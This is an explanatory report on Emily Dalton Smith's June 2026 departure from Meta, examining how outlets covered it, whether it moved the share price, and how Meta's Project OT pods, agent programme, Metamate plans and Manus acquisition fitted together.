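# Emily Dalton Smith's departure from Meta in June 2026 and the company's AI reorganisation

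## Who left Meta in June 2026, and what did the reports get right?

Emily Dalton Smith is a technology executive who joined Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in 2015. On 17 June 2026 she announced internally that she was leaving. Two months earlier, Meta had put her in charge of product work on the AI tools its own employees use, as part of a much larger plan to reorganise the company around AI. Nearly all other outlets' coverage of her exit is based on a story by the news agency Reuters, *Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company*.

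The agency also published a three-sentence version, *Exclusive-Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company* (Paul, 2026). It reported that Dalton Smith was leaving, according to an internal memo, that Meta had announced her role in April, and that she had been there since 2015. The longer story adds that she said she would stay for a time to work with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, on moving her team to "what's next", which she did not explain. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on whether she was leaving and said only that the company was still adding AI tools to Metamate, its main internal assistant.

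On the day, the evidence for the departure was one announcement that one news agency, Reuters, had seen. That is decent evidence, since Reuters quoted from it and also had a memo that Dalton Smith wrote to staff in May. But Meta had not publicly confirmed the departure, and nobody reported a leaving date.

Few details are available about Dalton Smith's career before April 2026. According to National Technology News' *Meta executive overseeing internal AI restructuring set to quit*, she led Meta's social-good and social-impact product teams for six years and moved into product management in 2021. Reuters lists two later posts, vice president of product management and head of product for Threads, Meta's Twitter-like app for short public posts. Her April 2026 appointment followed. Bosworth named her unit (a "pod", in Meta's vocabulary) in a memo that set out a plan called the Agent Transformation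 Accelerator, and made the unit responsible for Metamate.

The "agent" in that name is an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent works towards a goal, such as finding out why a sales report shows the wrong total and correcting it. The model proposes a first step, such as opening the file, and the software around it performs that step and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task is finished or a person stops it. To do office work, an agent needs access to the files, programs and message threads that an employee would use, so a company that wants agents has to rebuild its internal tools first. According to Reuters, Meta's aim was to have agents that could independently do some of the tasks its staff now do.

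Mark Zuckerberg and Bosworth ranked above Dalton Smith in this effort. Zuckerberg is Meta's founder and chief executive (Meta, 2026). Bosworth joined the company in 2006 and became chief technology officer in 2022, according to Stocktwits' *Meta’s CTO To Spearhead Company’s AI-Native Strategy*. He also runs Reality Labs, the division for virtual- and augmented-reality products, and in March 2026 he took charge of AI for Work, the programme to bring AI tools into employees' daily jobs.

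### What the other outlets changed

The rewrites mostly get the core facts right: Dalton Smith's name, the April appointment, the year she joined, and that she would work with Bosworth for a while longer. The problems are in the headlines and opening lines, and in a few words that changed from one version to the next.

The most common mistake in the reports was to describe Dalton Smith, who had worked at Meta for eleven years, as a new hire. Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026), a French report, says in its introduction that she was "Recrutée en avril" (recruited in April), and its headline says she had arrived two months before, but the body dates her arrival to 2015. The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months* has a milder form of the same contradiction, giving 2015 in one sentence and referring to "the work she was hired to lead" in the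 next. Both confuse her appointment to her latest post, which she held for two months, with her recruitment to the company. The mistake matters because it affects how readers explain her departure. An outsider who quits after eight weeks has probably recoiled from something she found there, whereas an employee of eleven years who leaves two months into a new post may want to get away from the post or the company, or may have had plans that predate April.

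Other headlines could suggest that she had already left. The Next Web used "departs", and People Matters, a site for personnel managers, used "exits company". This may just be the usual present tense of headlines. But on 17 June she still worked at Meta and had said she would stay for a transition. National Technology News noted that no precise timeline was public.

The accounts differ on how long she would stay. Reuters reported that she would work with Bosworth on transitioning the team to "what's next". National Technology News went slightly further, saying she had committed to staying until that transition was complete. The Next Web went further still and wrote that she would stay until she had handed over to a replacement, whom Meta had not yet named. This implies that Meta would keep the post and was looking for someone to fill it. Reuters' wording is consistent with a search for a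 successor, but equally consistent with a plan to merge the team into another or give it different work. The Next Web attributes the departure to "people familiar with the matter", so it may have had its own sources, but it quotes none of them. The replacement is best treated as a guess until something else supports it.

Some reports also overstated her rank. The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) did so in its title, and People Matters' headline put her "behind" both the AI overhaul and the layoffs. Reuters reported that she oversaw "a key piece" of the restructuring, the product side of the internal tools. Bosworth led the overall programme. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce as part of the same restructuring, but Reuters did not report that she had any part in that decision.

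Some reports also used wording that implies a motive. Clubic wrote in its headline that Dalton Smith slammed the door. The News International promised in its title to explain why she left, but the article gives no reason. Raghunath (2026) used "resigns" in the title of an article for investors, *Meta AI Restructuring Executive Emily Dalton Smith Resigns Following Decade of Leadership*. That is a natural reading of Dalton Smith's own announcement, but it goes slightly beyond "leaving". Reuters reported no reason from either her or Meta.

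### Did her exit sink the share price?

The boldest claim in the coverage links Dalton Smith's departure to a fall in Meta's share price. Prior (2026), in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Stock Price Slides Over 5% As Key AI Executive Departs*, wrote that the shares dropped "after news broke" of the departure. Raghunath put the 5% fall at the top of an article about her exit, without quite saying that her exit caused the fall.

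Meta's share price did fall. MarketBeat (2026), a stock-data service, gives a previous close of $600.21 and a price of $567.58 on 17 June, a loss of $32.63 a share, or 5.4%. As a rough estimate, a 5% fall to $568 implies a starting price near $598 and a loss of about $30 a share, or about $75 billion across 2.5 billion shares. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, supports that share count, listing 2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B shares on 24 April, or 2.54 billion in all. With that count and the exact fall in price, the loss is about $83 billion, compared with first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion.

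Reuters' story appeared before trading ended at 4 p.m. in New York, so it could have moved the share price. The reprints give only a date, but The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, timestamped its rewrite 11:59 p.m. local time, which is 2:59 p.m. in New York, and last changed it six minutes later. That rewrite already mentions Threads and the offer to stay on, so the main points of the longer Reuters story were public with about an hour of trading left. How much earlier the story came out is unknown.

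At 2 p.m. New York time that same afternoon, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left interest rates unchanged but published projections in which nine of its eighteen officials expected at least one rise by the end of 2026. Ringside's *Post-Bell · June 17* (2026), a daily market newsletter, charted Meta's shares by the hour and found that their slide steepened after the Fed's decision, which implies that they were already falling. The Fed's decision and the Reuters story may therefore have reached investors within an hour of each other, so timing alone cannot show how much each affected the shares.

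When rates rise, shares whose price depends on profits far in the future fall most, because investors discount those profits. At a rate of 4%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today; at 5% it is worth about $61, or 9% less. The same change takes only 1% off $100 due next year. Among the large companies, Ringside treats Meta as the extreme case. Carew and Shankar (2026), in *US STOCKS-Wall Street sinks on bets Fed will hike rates this year*, reported that all eleven industry sectors of the S&P 500 closed lower, with communications services, Meta's sector, falling most. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Retreat on Hawkish Fed Outlook* (2026) reports that the business-software company Salesforce fell more than 4%. Chipmakers rose, recovering from a rout the day before.

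| 17 June 2026 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | −5.4% | MarketBeat |
| Salesforce | −4.2% | Trading Economics |
| Microsoft | −3.6% | Ringside |
| Amazon | −3.4% | Ringside |
| Communications services fund | −3.1% | Ringside |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% | Carew and Shankar |
| S&P 500 | −1.2% | Carew and Shankar |
| Broadcom (chips) | +4.3% | Ringside |

The Fed may not explain all of Meta's fall. The day's selling was concentrated in large internet and software companies, so Microsoft and Amazon are a better comparison than the market as a whole. (Trading Economics reports slightly larger falls for them than Ringside does, 3.8% and 3.5%.) Had Meta fallen in line with those two, it would have lost between $52 billion and $58 billion, which leaves about $25 billion to $31 billion that may be particular to Meta. The day's drop in the S&P 500 would imply a loss of only about 1.5% for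 Meta, based on MarketBeat's "beta" of 1.23, which means that the share has tended to move 1.23% for every 1% move in the market. But beta is an average over all kinds of days.

The value of Dalton Smith's own work could hardly explain the remainder. She ran product for software that Meta built for its own staff, and $25 billion is more than ten times the roughly $2 billion that Meta paid in December for Manus, a company that makes AI agents. It is more reasonable to claim that investors took her departure as a sign of trouble in the whole reorganisation. MarketBeat filed the news under "negative sentiment" for roughly that reason, as a risk to leadership and execution. But that entry comes from an automatically generated list of the week's headlines, which also includes criticism of Meta's shares as too expensive and its AI spending as too aggressive. The list has good news too, including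 500 million monthly users for Threads, the app whose product work Dalton Smith once led.

Ringside attributed the extra fall to unease about Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and AI chips, and didn't mention Dalton Smith. Meta expected that spending to exceed $125 billion in 2026. Reuters had been first to report her exit, but its closing market report, by Carew and Shankar, also left it out. The report did cover changes of chief executive at other companies. It said that the exchange operator CME Group fell 3.5% after announcing that its chief executive would step down, and that Allbirds, a shoe company turned AI company, rose 39% on a day when it changed its name and appointed a new chief executive.

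A small effect is still possible. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the exact time of Reuters' first alert might reveal one, but none of the articles that linked the two events made that comparison. The figures do rule out any confident claim that a product executive's departure cost Meta's shareholders $75 billion or more. The closing price wasn't a new low either. According to StatMuse (2026), Meta had closed at $568.39 on Thursday 11 June, 81 cents above its close on the 17th. The whole market then rallied on news of a preliminary peace deal between the United States and Iran, and Meta's fall on Wednesday the 17th erased almost exactly what it had gained since that Thursday.

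## How did Meta plan to reorganise work around AI?

Dalton Smith's job was part of Meta's attempt to operate with smaller teams, fewer managers and AI agents doing much of the daily work. Meta's internal name for the plan was Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation". The public first learned of it on 26 August 2026, ten weeks after the news of her departure, when Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). According to the long extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026), the investigation drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people who knew the company's workings. Most later accounts retell this investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. The outline is still solid, because Meta confirmed that the project existed,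 that it had two stages and that its most drastic scenarios cut some teams by 60%.

### Where the idea came from

In 2025, before the project began, Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, travelled to Asia. Three people told Reuters that the two admired how startups there had built their organisation charts around AI. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Gleit said she had spent "quite a bit of time" in Meta's Singapore office, that some American teams had borrowed from its way of working, and that many of the ideas were bottom-up. Both accounts can be true, but Gleit, speaking on the record, gave Meta's own staff a good part of the credit.

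In 2025, Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management at Meta, also set up five "tech pods" as a trial, each with two or three engineers and a designer, all equipped with AI tools. TechSpot reports that these teams had to produce prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following the usual six-month planning cycle. Archibong compared this to basketball, where a fast break "lets you take more shots". A pod can fit six sprints into half a year, so if prototypes take little work, it can try several ideas and drop the bad ones rather than argue for months about which one to pursue.

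The trial was small, with 15 to 20 people in all, and it tested building prototypes. A prototype doesn't have to run continuously for Instagram's users, so even a complete success wouldn't have shown whether so few people could maintain a mature product.

By October, an internal post called the "AI-Native Playbook" was encouraging other teams to adopt the small-team model, according to Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. ("AI-native" is Meta's label for an organisation designed from the start around AI tools and agents.) Zuckerberg and his senior executives held the retreat at his compound in Hawaii, where Reuters reports they devised Project OT, in January 2026. If those dates are right, the small-team model existed before the retreat, and they probably added the scale and the idea of using the new structure to cut jobs.

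Zuckerberg hinted at this on a call with investors the same month, when he said Meta was "elevating individual contributors, and flattening teams" (DZRH News, *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*, 2026). Individual contributors are employees who don't manage anyone.

### How a pod works

A conventional product team at Meta had 10 to 20 specialists, including engineers, designers and product managers. The Playbook replaced it with a pod of three to five people who all had the title "builder". An engineer in a pod might take on design tasks, for example, using AI tools to make up for a lack of design training. One Project OT document, quoted by Arise News, described a workplace with automated workflows, in which anything new would be "AI-first".

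Meta also planned to remove the middle managers between the pods and the unit head, who would oversee 30 to 50 people. If each old team of 10 to 20 people had its own manager, a group of 40 needed two to four managers below the head. Under the plan, the same 40 people would form about ten pods, and the unit head would be their only manager.

Meta gave the day-to-day running of pods to pod leads, who had no formal authority as managers. One internal announcement called this a "village approach". The arrangement confused some of the people involved. TechSpot quotes an employee with a pod to manage who complained of "not getting access to ratings & manager tools". That employee was responsible for a team's work but had no say over its members' ratings, which affect pay and promotion at Meta.

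The unit head could not easily fill the gap either, since meeting each of 50 people for half an hour a week would take 25 hours. The design therefore needed another way for the head to know what everyone was doing. According to The Next Web, human-resources staff and unspecified "AI systems" would support unit heads, while "agent-assisted analysis" would set daily priorities. Meta declined to explain what the AI systems were, and said only that "performance rating and promotion decisions were and are made by people, not AI". In April, DZRH News had carried a Reuters report that managers in some restructured teams at Reality Labs, Bosworth's division, monitored large groups through AI-generated reports on their performance. This is consistent with Meta's statement, because a manager can make the decision and still depend heavily on an AI summary, especially when they have 50 subordinates.

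Meta also wanted the remaining staff to be unusually good. Planners wrote about "talent-dense" teams, and the HR department built a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including a hypothetical "10X Performer". People familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta would spend some of the savings from job cuts on large compensation packages for top AI engineers.

By June 2026 at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted some version of the pod, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The number of people working this way is unclear from that count. Eleven groups of 30 to 50 would total 330 to 550 people, but some conversions were much larger. A pilot in Reality Labs gave about 1,000 employees in developer tools the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" or "AI Org Lead", according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working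 with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*, which relies on a Business Insider report.

### Where the 60% came from

The most striking number in Reuters' investigation is that executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. It sounds extreme, but it is well within what the pod model implies if one pod takes over the whole job of one old team:

| Size of old team | Cut if a pod of five replaces it | Cut if a pod of three replaces it |
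|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 50% | 70% |
| 20 people | 75% | 85% |

A 60% cut means four people doing the work of ten, which is towards the mild end of the table.

Pods alone don't require job cuts. Meta could divide a team of 20 into five pods of four without anyone leaving. It described the Reality Labs pilot in similar terms, insisting that team size would stay the same and that simultaneous layoffs in the division were unrelated to the new structure. But Project OT combined pods with a second idea, that a pod with AI agents could match the output of a team two or three times its size.

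For a team to lose 60% of its members and still do all its work, agents would have to make each remaining person 2.5 times as productive. longform.social's *Meta moves fast toward a world where AI builds the software* (2026) reports that chief financial officer Susan Li told investors on the January call that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and that the heaviest users of AI tools had gained 80% in a year. With a 30% gain, ten people's work takes about eight people. With an 80% gain, it takes between five and six. Even on Meta's own figures, four people could replace ten only if agents improved a great deal during 2026 or if Meta gave up some of the work.

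Under the plan, Meta could shrink a team by offering people roles in new units, laying them off, closing vacant positions or pushing out those it rated as poor performers. It planned to do this in two waves, in May and November, but Zuckerberg called off planning for the second just before the first began. One human-resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of 2022–23, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff.

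Meta replied that these were scenarios. It said it had asked "some teams" to study the possible effects of redeployments, closed vacancies and cuts, and that "it was never assumed" that every scenario would go ahead. According to Politis, Meta also said that the scenarios always included redeployment as an alternative to layoffs and left out several major units, and that the company never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce.

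Reuters had not accused Meta of that last intention, and its other figures don't suggest it. If Meta made the reductions through layoffs alone, cutting 60% of the staff in teams that employed about 42% of its workforce would shrink the company by 25%, the cut the human-resources executive had in mind. If it also redeployed people, it could apply the 60% scenarios to more teams with the same number of layoffs. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely guesses that Meta was planning to lay off 30% to 40% of its staff. According to The Next Web, Meta had not yet settled on a number of layoffs for the second wave when its leaders called it off.

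Meta and Reuters therefore largely agree on the 60% figure. Both describe it as the product of scenario-planning exercises, although Reuters' sources spoke of "many" teams and Meta of "certain" ones. They differ more on how serious the planning was. "Exercise" seems too mild a word for a plan that set months for both waves, had already changed the structure of at least 11 units and led to a first round of layoffs on schedule. But no published document shows that Meta ever adopted a 60% cut for any particular team.

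### Are small teams better?

The usual argument for small teams is that people spend less time coordinating. Four people form six pairs and 15 people form 105, so a large team has many more pairs in which someone can be out of date or disagree. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI research, used this argument in October 2025 when he cut about 600 jobs from the company's AI unit. He wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025) that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would have "more scope and impact". Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reports that Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, similarly told staff across the company in May 2026 that a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams" would make Meta more productive and the work more rewarding.

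The saving is smaller than it looks, because ten pods working on one product still have to coordinate with each other. The design left much of that coordination to AI. Ishi Thakur, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group quoted by longform.social, sees the design as a sign of a growing belief that management layers will matter less "as AI absorbs coordination and execution tasks".

Gergely agrees that a small team can do very well if its members are senior, have sound judgment and know their field thoroughly, and that startups' engineering teams are getting smaller. But those startups grew slowly and never had to cut most of a team. When a company cuts a team from 15 people to four, the 11 who leave take with them whatever they knew about why the system works as it does. Gergely talked with teams at Meta that had lost key engineers when the company reassigned those engineers to produce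 training data for AI.

Small pods also have trouble covering absences. If one member of a five-person pod is on holiday, one is ill and one has an appointment, two people are left to do everything. The problem is worse outside office hours, because large internet services keep an engineer "on call" at all times to respond to automatic fault alerts. Gergely says a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. If each takes a week at a time, they are on call one week in six, whereas the two or three engineers in a pod like Archibong's would be on call every second or third week. Several pods could share a rota, but then the engineer on call may never have worked on the system that failed.

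Gergely also objects that a team with no spare capacity has little time to try things that aren't urgent, and that junior engineers learn less when they have few experienced colleagues and spend most of their day with an AI model. These losses would emerge too slowly to show up in a four-week sprint, which is a reason not to put much weight on early pilots.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, also doubted that the agents were ready. He told the outlet that quoted Thakur that, for companies of Meta's size, agents could lead engineering "only in tightly scoped domains today". He wanted companies to set up automated tests, approval gates and clear routes for passing problems to a human before they reduced developers' direct responsibility. Meta also seems to have reconsidered its plans for managers. By September it was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they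 would like to lead teams again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

### Who ran what, and where Dalton Smith fitted in

Project OT concerned how many people were on a team and who managed them. It could work only if Meta also had agents good enough to do the work, and Bosworth was largely responsible for providing them.

Bosworth's responsibility grew quickly in the spring of 2026. In March he took over AI for Work from another executive, Guy Rosen. Shopifreaks' *Meta puts CTO Andrew Bosworth in charge of "AI For Work"* (2026), citing a memo seen by the Wall Street Journal, says the programme aims to help Meta compete with leaner, AI-native startups. Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026) links the appointment to a wish to remove organisational layers. AI for Work therefore shared some of Project OT's goals before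 most employees could have heard of that project.

The same month, Maher Saba, a Reality Labs vice president who had long worked under Bosworth, announced a new unit called Applied AI Engineering. It reported to Bosworth and had up to 50 employees per manager, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. One team built interfaces and tools, while another carried out tasks, collected data and wrote evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Their results went to Wang's researchers, who build Meta's AI models, and Saba called the arrangement a "data engine" for improving those models faster. The goal was for agents eventually to do most of the building, testing and shipping of Meta's products while staff monitored them. Saba first asked for volunteers, then in April made transfers compulsory for the engineers he selected.

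On 20 April Bosworth sent staff a memo renaming AI for Work the Agent Transformation Accelerator (ATA). Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes Bosworth's memo on how Meta meant to divide work between people and software: "Our agents primarily do the work", while employees' role was "to direct, review and help them improve".

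The last part, helping agents improve, was new. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026) quotes Bosworth's aim of "a closed loop", in which an agent attempts a task, an employee steps in where it goes wrong, and the agent can "automatically see" where that happened and do better next time. Each correction would reduce the need for later ones, so employees should do a smaller share of the work over time. Bosworth didn't explain how the training would work, but promised to be "rigorous" about collecting data on "all the types of interactions" that employees have at work. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the data would include recordings of employees' clicks and keystrokes.

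According to Meta's official biography of its technology chief, *Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, ATA was meant to use AI agents to transform how the company works and to speed up improvements to its core models. Employees both used the new tools and were a source of training data for them.

| Part of the reorganisation | Who led it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Project OT | Zuckerberg and his senior executives | Team structures, redeployments and job cuts |
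| AI for Work, renamed ATA in April 2026 | Rosen, then Bosworth from March 2026 | AI tools and agents for Meta's own staff, and data to improve them |
| Applied AI Engineering | Saba, reporting to Bosworth | Tools, training data and tests for agents, especially those that write code |
| Product work on internal AI tools, within ATA | Dalton Smith, from April 2026 | Bringing Meta's internal AI tools together and improving them |

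AI for Work and ATA are therefore two names for the same programme. Project OT was a separate, broader effort, and nothing published so far shows that ATA was formally part of it. In practice the two depended on each other. Pods of three to five people made sense only if ATA delivered capable agents, and Project OT moved people into improving those agents. Meta told Reuters that Project OT was partly meant to move staff into priority areas such as producing training data, which was part of what Saba's unit did.

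According to The Next Web, Meta told employees in April that Dalton Smith would lead product work to consolidate and improve its internal AI tools. No published account mentions her helping to design the pods, choose which managers to remove or draw up the 60% scenarios. Her team had to supply the everyday software for a way of working that Meta had already begun to introduce. When she took the job, the Playbook was about six months old, Project OT was about three months old, and the first layoffs were a month away.

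## What was her team building?

Dalton Smith's team was trying to turn Metamate, the assistant Meta's employees already had, into one program for nearly all of their AI-assisted work. Reuters reported that Bosworth's April memo had made her unit responsible for the "memory systems, automations and shared product experiences that make AI useful for everyone". Most public information about the plan comes from a second memo she wrote to staff in May.

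Metamate was about three years old by then. In June 2023, The Verge's *Meta is giving its employees access to an AI chatbot* reported that Meta was starting to offer it to a small group of staff. It used company data to summarise meetings, write code and debug features, and employees could write their own prompts (instructions to the model) and share them with colleagues. Analytics Drift's *Meta Launches Metamate* dates the public announcement to 20 August 2024. By then it could also recap an employee's work, search Meta's internal wikis and draw charts from data, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Launches Metamate, an AI-Powered Assistant for Internal Teams*. Teams could write custom agents in a scripting language similar to Python.

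The models behind Metamate have changed over time. Agarwal (2024), citing the Financial Times, wrote that Meta had built it on its own Llama models and hoped to make it "the world's best enterprise assistant". Fortune (2024) reported that it also used GPT-4, from Meta's rival OpenAI. The news aggregator Particle.news reported that by late 2025 Metamate used Meta's own models, while a separate internal coding tool used Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear which model Metamate used when Dalton Smith took over.

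In January 2026 Meta told a conference that half its workforce used Metamate every day, according to National Technology News. The 8,000 people Meta laid off in May were 10% of its staff, so half would be about 40,000 people. The figure is Meta's own, and it presumably includes people who ask one quick question a day as well as people who work in Metamate all day. Meta wanted employees to use Metamate in the second way well before it appointed Dalton Smith. The agenda for @Scale's *AI & DATA 2025* (2025), one of Meta's engineering conferences, included a talk called "Metamate from Chatbot to Coworker".

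### Too many assistants

By spring 2026 Metamate was one of several AI tools in use at Meta. Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles* lists it with DevMate, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code as tools that Meta was adopting as standard. Employees had also built their own. eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* describes two that were spreading, My Claw and Second Brain. Second Brain's creator introduced it to colleagues as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff".

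| Tool | Origin | Use at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Metamate | Meta | General assistant |
| DevMate | Meta | Coding |
| My Claw | Meta | Personal agent that reads chat, email and files, and contacts colleagues or their agents |
| Second Brain | Meta, using Claude | Indexing project documents and answering questions about them |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Coding |
| Gemini and NotebookLM | Google | General assistant and research assistant |
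| Manus | Start-up that Meta bought in December 2025 | General agent, also used for dashboards and small websites |

Meta had encouraged this variety. Gazetteer SF quotes an internal memo promising staff "the best possible AI tools", and the Israeli business site CTech reports that managers urged people to join frequent hackathons, where they built their own tools. Letting employees build their own tools is a good way to find out what they want, but it leaves a company with overlapping programs that don't share information.

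Dalton Smith acknowledged in her memo that the tools were fragmented. Reuters doesn't give her reasoning in detail, but some of the problems are easy to guess. An employee who has loaded a project's documents into Second Brain has to explain the project again to a coding agent. Each tool needs its own connection to company files, which someone has to keep secure. Bosworth also wanted agents to learn from employees' corrections, which is harder when employees make them in half a dozen programs, some from other companies.

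### What the May memo promised

Dalton Smith wanted Metamate to be "the starting point for all kinds of work", such as in-depth research, prototyping a new feature and putting together a sales presentation. She described four additions to it. Meta has not published their design, so the explanations here are based on how such functions usually work.

Metamate would search and navigate work files. An AI model's training data doesn't include a document that someone wrote yesterday, and the model can't process all of a company's documents at once. Software therefore usually splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts an employee's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. An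 agent that navigates can also open a folder, follow a link from one document to another and search again if the results are poor.

For this, Metamate needs to read documents and probably email and chat, all of which My Claw could already read. It also has to check each result against the employee's permissions. Otherwise anyone at Meta could ask about the next round of layoffs and get an answer from the planners' files. Analytics India Magazine wrote in 2024 that Metamate was "trained on" internal documents. If that was literally true, permissions would be a harder problem, because a model trained on a confidential file can't reliably reveal its contents to one employee and withhold them from another. But the phrase may just be a loose description of search.

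The coding feature is less clear. Reuters describes it as coordinating coding from chats, while National Technology News describes it as generating code based on conversations. Metamate could already write code in 2023, so coordination is probably the new part. If so, an employee would ask for a change in a chat, and Metamate would pass the request to a coding agent. The agent would edit a separate copy of the code, run the tests and post the result for a person to approve. If several agents were working, the employee could see in the same chat which had finished and which were stuck. Such agents need more access than a search tool because they have to change code and run programs as well as read.

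Dalton Smith also promised "persistent memory" of people's work. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless software stores it. An assistant with memory saves short notes, for example that an employee is preparing a product launch and prefers brief answers, and adds the relevant notes to the model's input next time. If Metamate was to remember people's work in general, and not only their conversations with it, it would also need to draw on their files, messages and calendars. Over months the notes would become a detailed profile of each employee. Meta would have to decide who else could read that profile, how long to keep it and how employees could correct it. (Meta's recording of employees' clicks and keystrokes was a separate programme.)

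The last addition was "polished dashboards and microsites", including those from Manus. A dashboard is a page of charts that updates as the data behind it changes, and a microsite is a website of a few pages with a single purpose. To make one, an agent needs access to live business data and permission to publish the page on a server where colleagues can open it. Publishing complicates access, since everyone who opens the page sees figures that perhaps only its creator had the right to look up.

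### One task from start to finish

Dalton Smith's example of a sales presentation shows how the parts might fit together. The details below are invented for illustration.

An employee who sells advertising is meeting a shoe retailer on Thursday and asks Metamate for ten slides on how the retailer's advertisements performed last quarter. Metamate's stored notes include the employee's preference for one chart per slide. A file search finds the slides from the previous meeting, plus notes in which the client complained about the cost per order. An agent then queries the advertising database and finds that the client spent $400,000 and received 20,000 orders, or $20 an order, down from $25 a year earlier. Because the client had complained about this cost, the agent puts the comparison on the first slide.

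The employee also wants to give the client a page for estimating how many orders a larger budget would bring. Metamate passes the request to a coding agent, which writes and tests the page and publishes it as a microsite once the employee approves. With the separate tools, the employee might have searched for the notes in Second Brain, drawn the charts in Metamate and made the page in Manus, copying the results from one program to the next.

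A single assistant could also spread a mistake further, so someone still has to check the work before Thursday. Suppose the file search finds a rival retailer's results in the same folder. The employee is allowed to see them but the client isn't, so checking the employee's permissions won't keep those results off the slides. Or the database might count returned shoes as orders. The $20 figure would then be too low in both the presentation and the microsite.

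### Did the new features arrive on time?

Dalton Smith wrote that her team expected the new features to be available in Metamate from 1 June. That was six weeks after Bosworth's memo of 20 April and no more than a month after her own. The schedule is believable if the team was mainly connecting tools that already worked, but very tight if it had to rebuild them.

No available source shows that the team met the target. Meta told Reuters on 17 June that it was still adding AI tools to Metamate, which could mean a delay or a partial release. By September Meta was encouraging employees to use its own agent platform, according to Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, but that doesn't show what Metamate could do in June. The only publicly known obstacle, a serious one, was to the Manus part of the plan.

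### How Meta bought and lost Manus

Manus makes a general-purpose AI agent that browses the internet, does research and writes reports. Its founders started the company in China in 2022 and later moved its operations to Singapore, which gave it access to American AI models and advanced chips, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) dates the move to July 2025 and reports that by 17 December Manus had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a year. Meta bought it on 29 December for about $2 billion, though *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* puts the value at up to $2.5 billion. At the time, Meta called the product "one of the leading autonomous general-purpose agents", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

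Chinese regulators began investigating almost immediately. In March 2026 they summoned two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from travelling abroad (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition*). On 27 April China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* attributes the order to the agency's office for security reviews of foreign investment.

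The order was a single sentence with no explanation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which the firm takes as a sign that China was concerned with the Chinese business behind Manus, not its Singapore address. On that reading, a start-up that moved its headquarters abroad could still fall within China's reach if its technology or founders came from China.

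China issued the order one week after Bosworth's memo and before Dalton Smith's, so she was telling staff to expect dashboards and microsites from Manus when Meta had already been ordered to give the company up. She may have thought that the deal would survive or that the separation would be slow. Meta may also have intended to build its own versions. Reuters does call them "Manus-like features" at one point, and says that including them made the project especially sensitive.

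Meta then cut the connection almost exactly when the features were due. Fan and Griffin, in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, reported on 11 June that Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems since the start of the month. Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. In an internal memo about "sunsetting" the tool, Meta told staff to move existing projects onto its own systems and start no new ones. Manus customers could still connect the agent to Instagram and to Meta's software for managing advertisements. But the cut-off applied to Meta's internal data, which Metamate's dashboards would have needed.

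Ending Meta's ownership of Manus took longer. Manus's earlier investors had already received their money, and its staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. The founders considered raising about $1 billion to help buy the company back at the price Meta had paid. By July the Chinese technology company Tencent, one of the earlier investors, was in talks to take the largest stake, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

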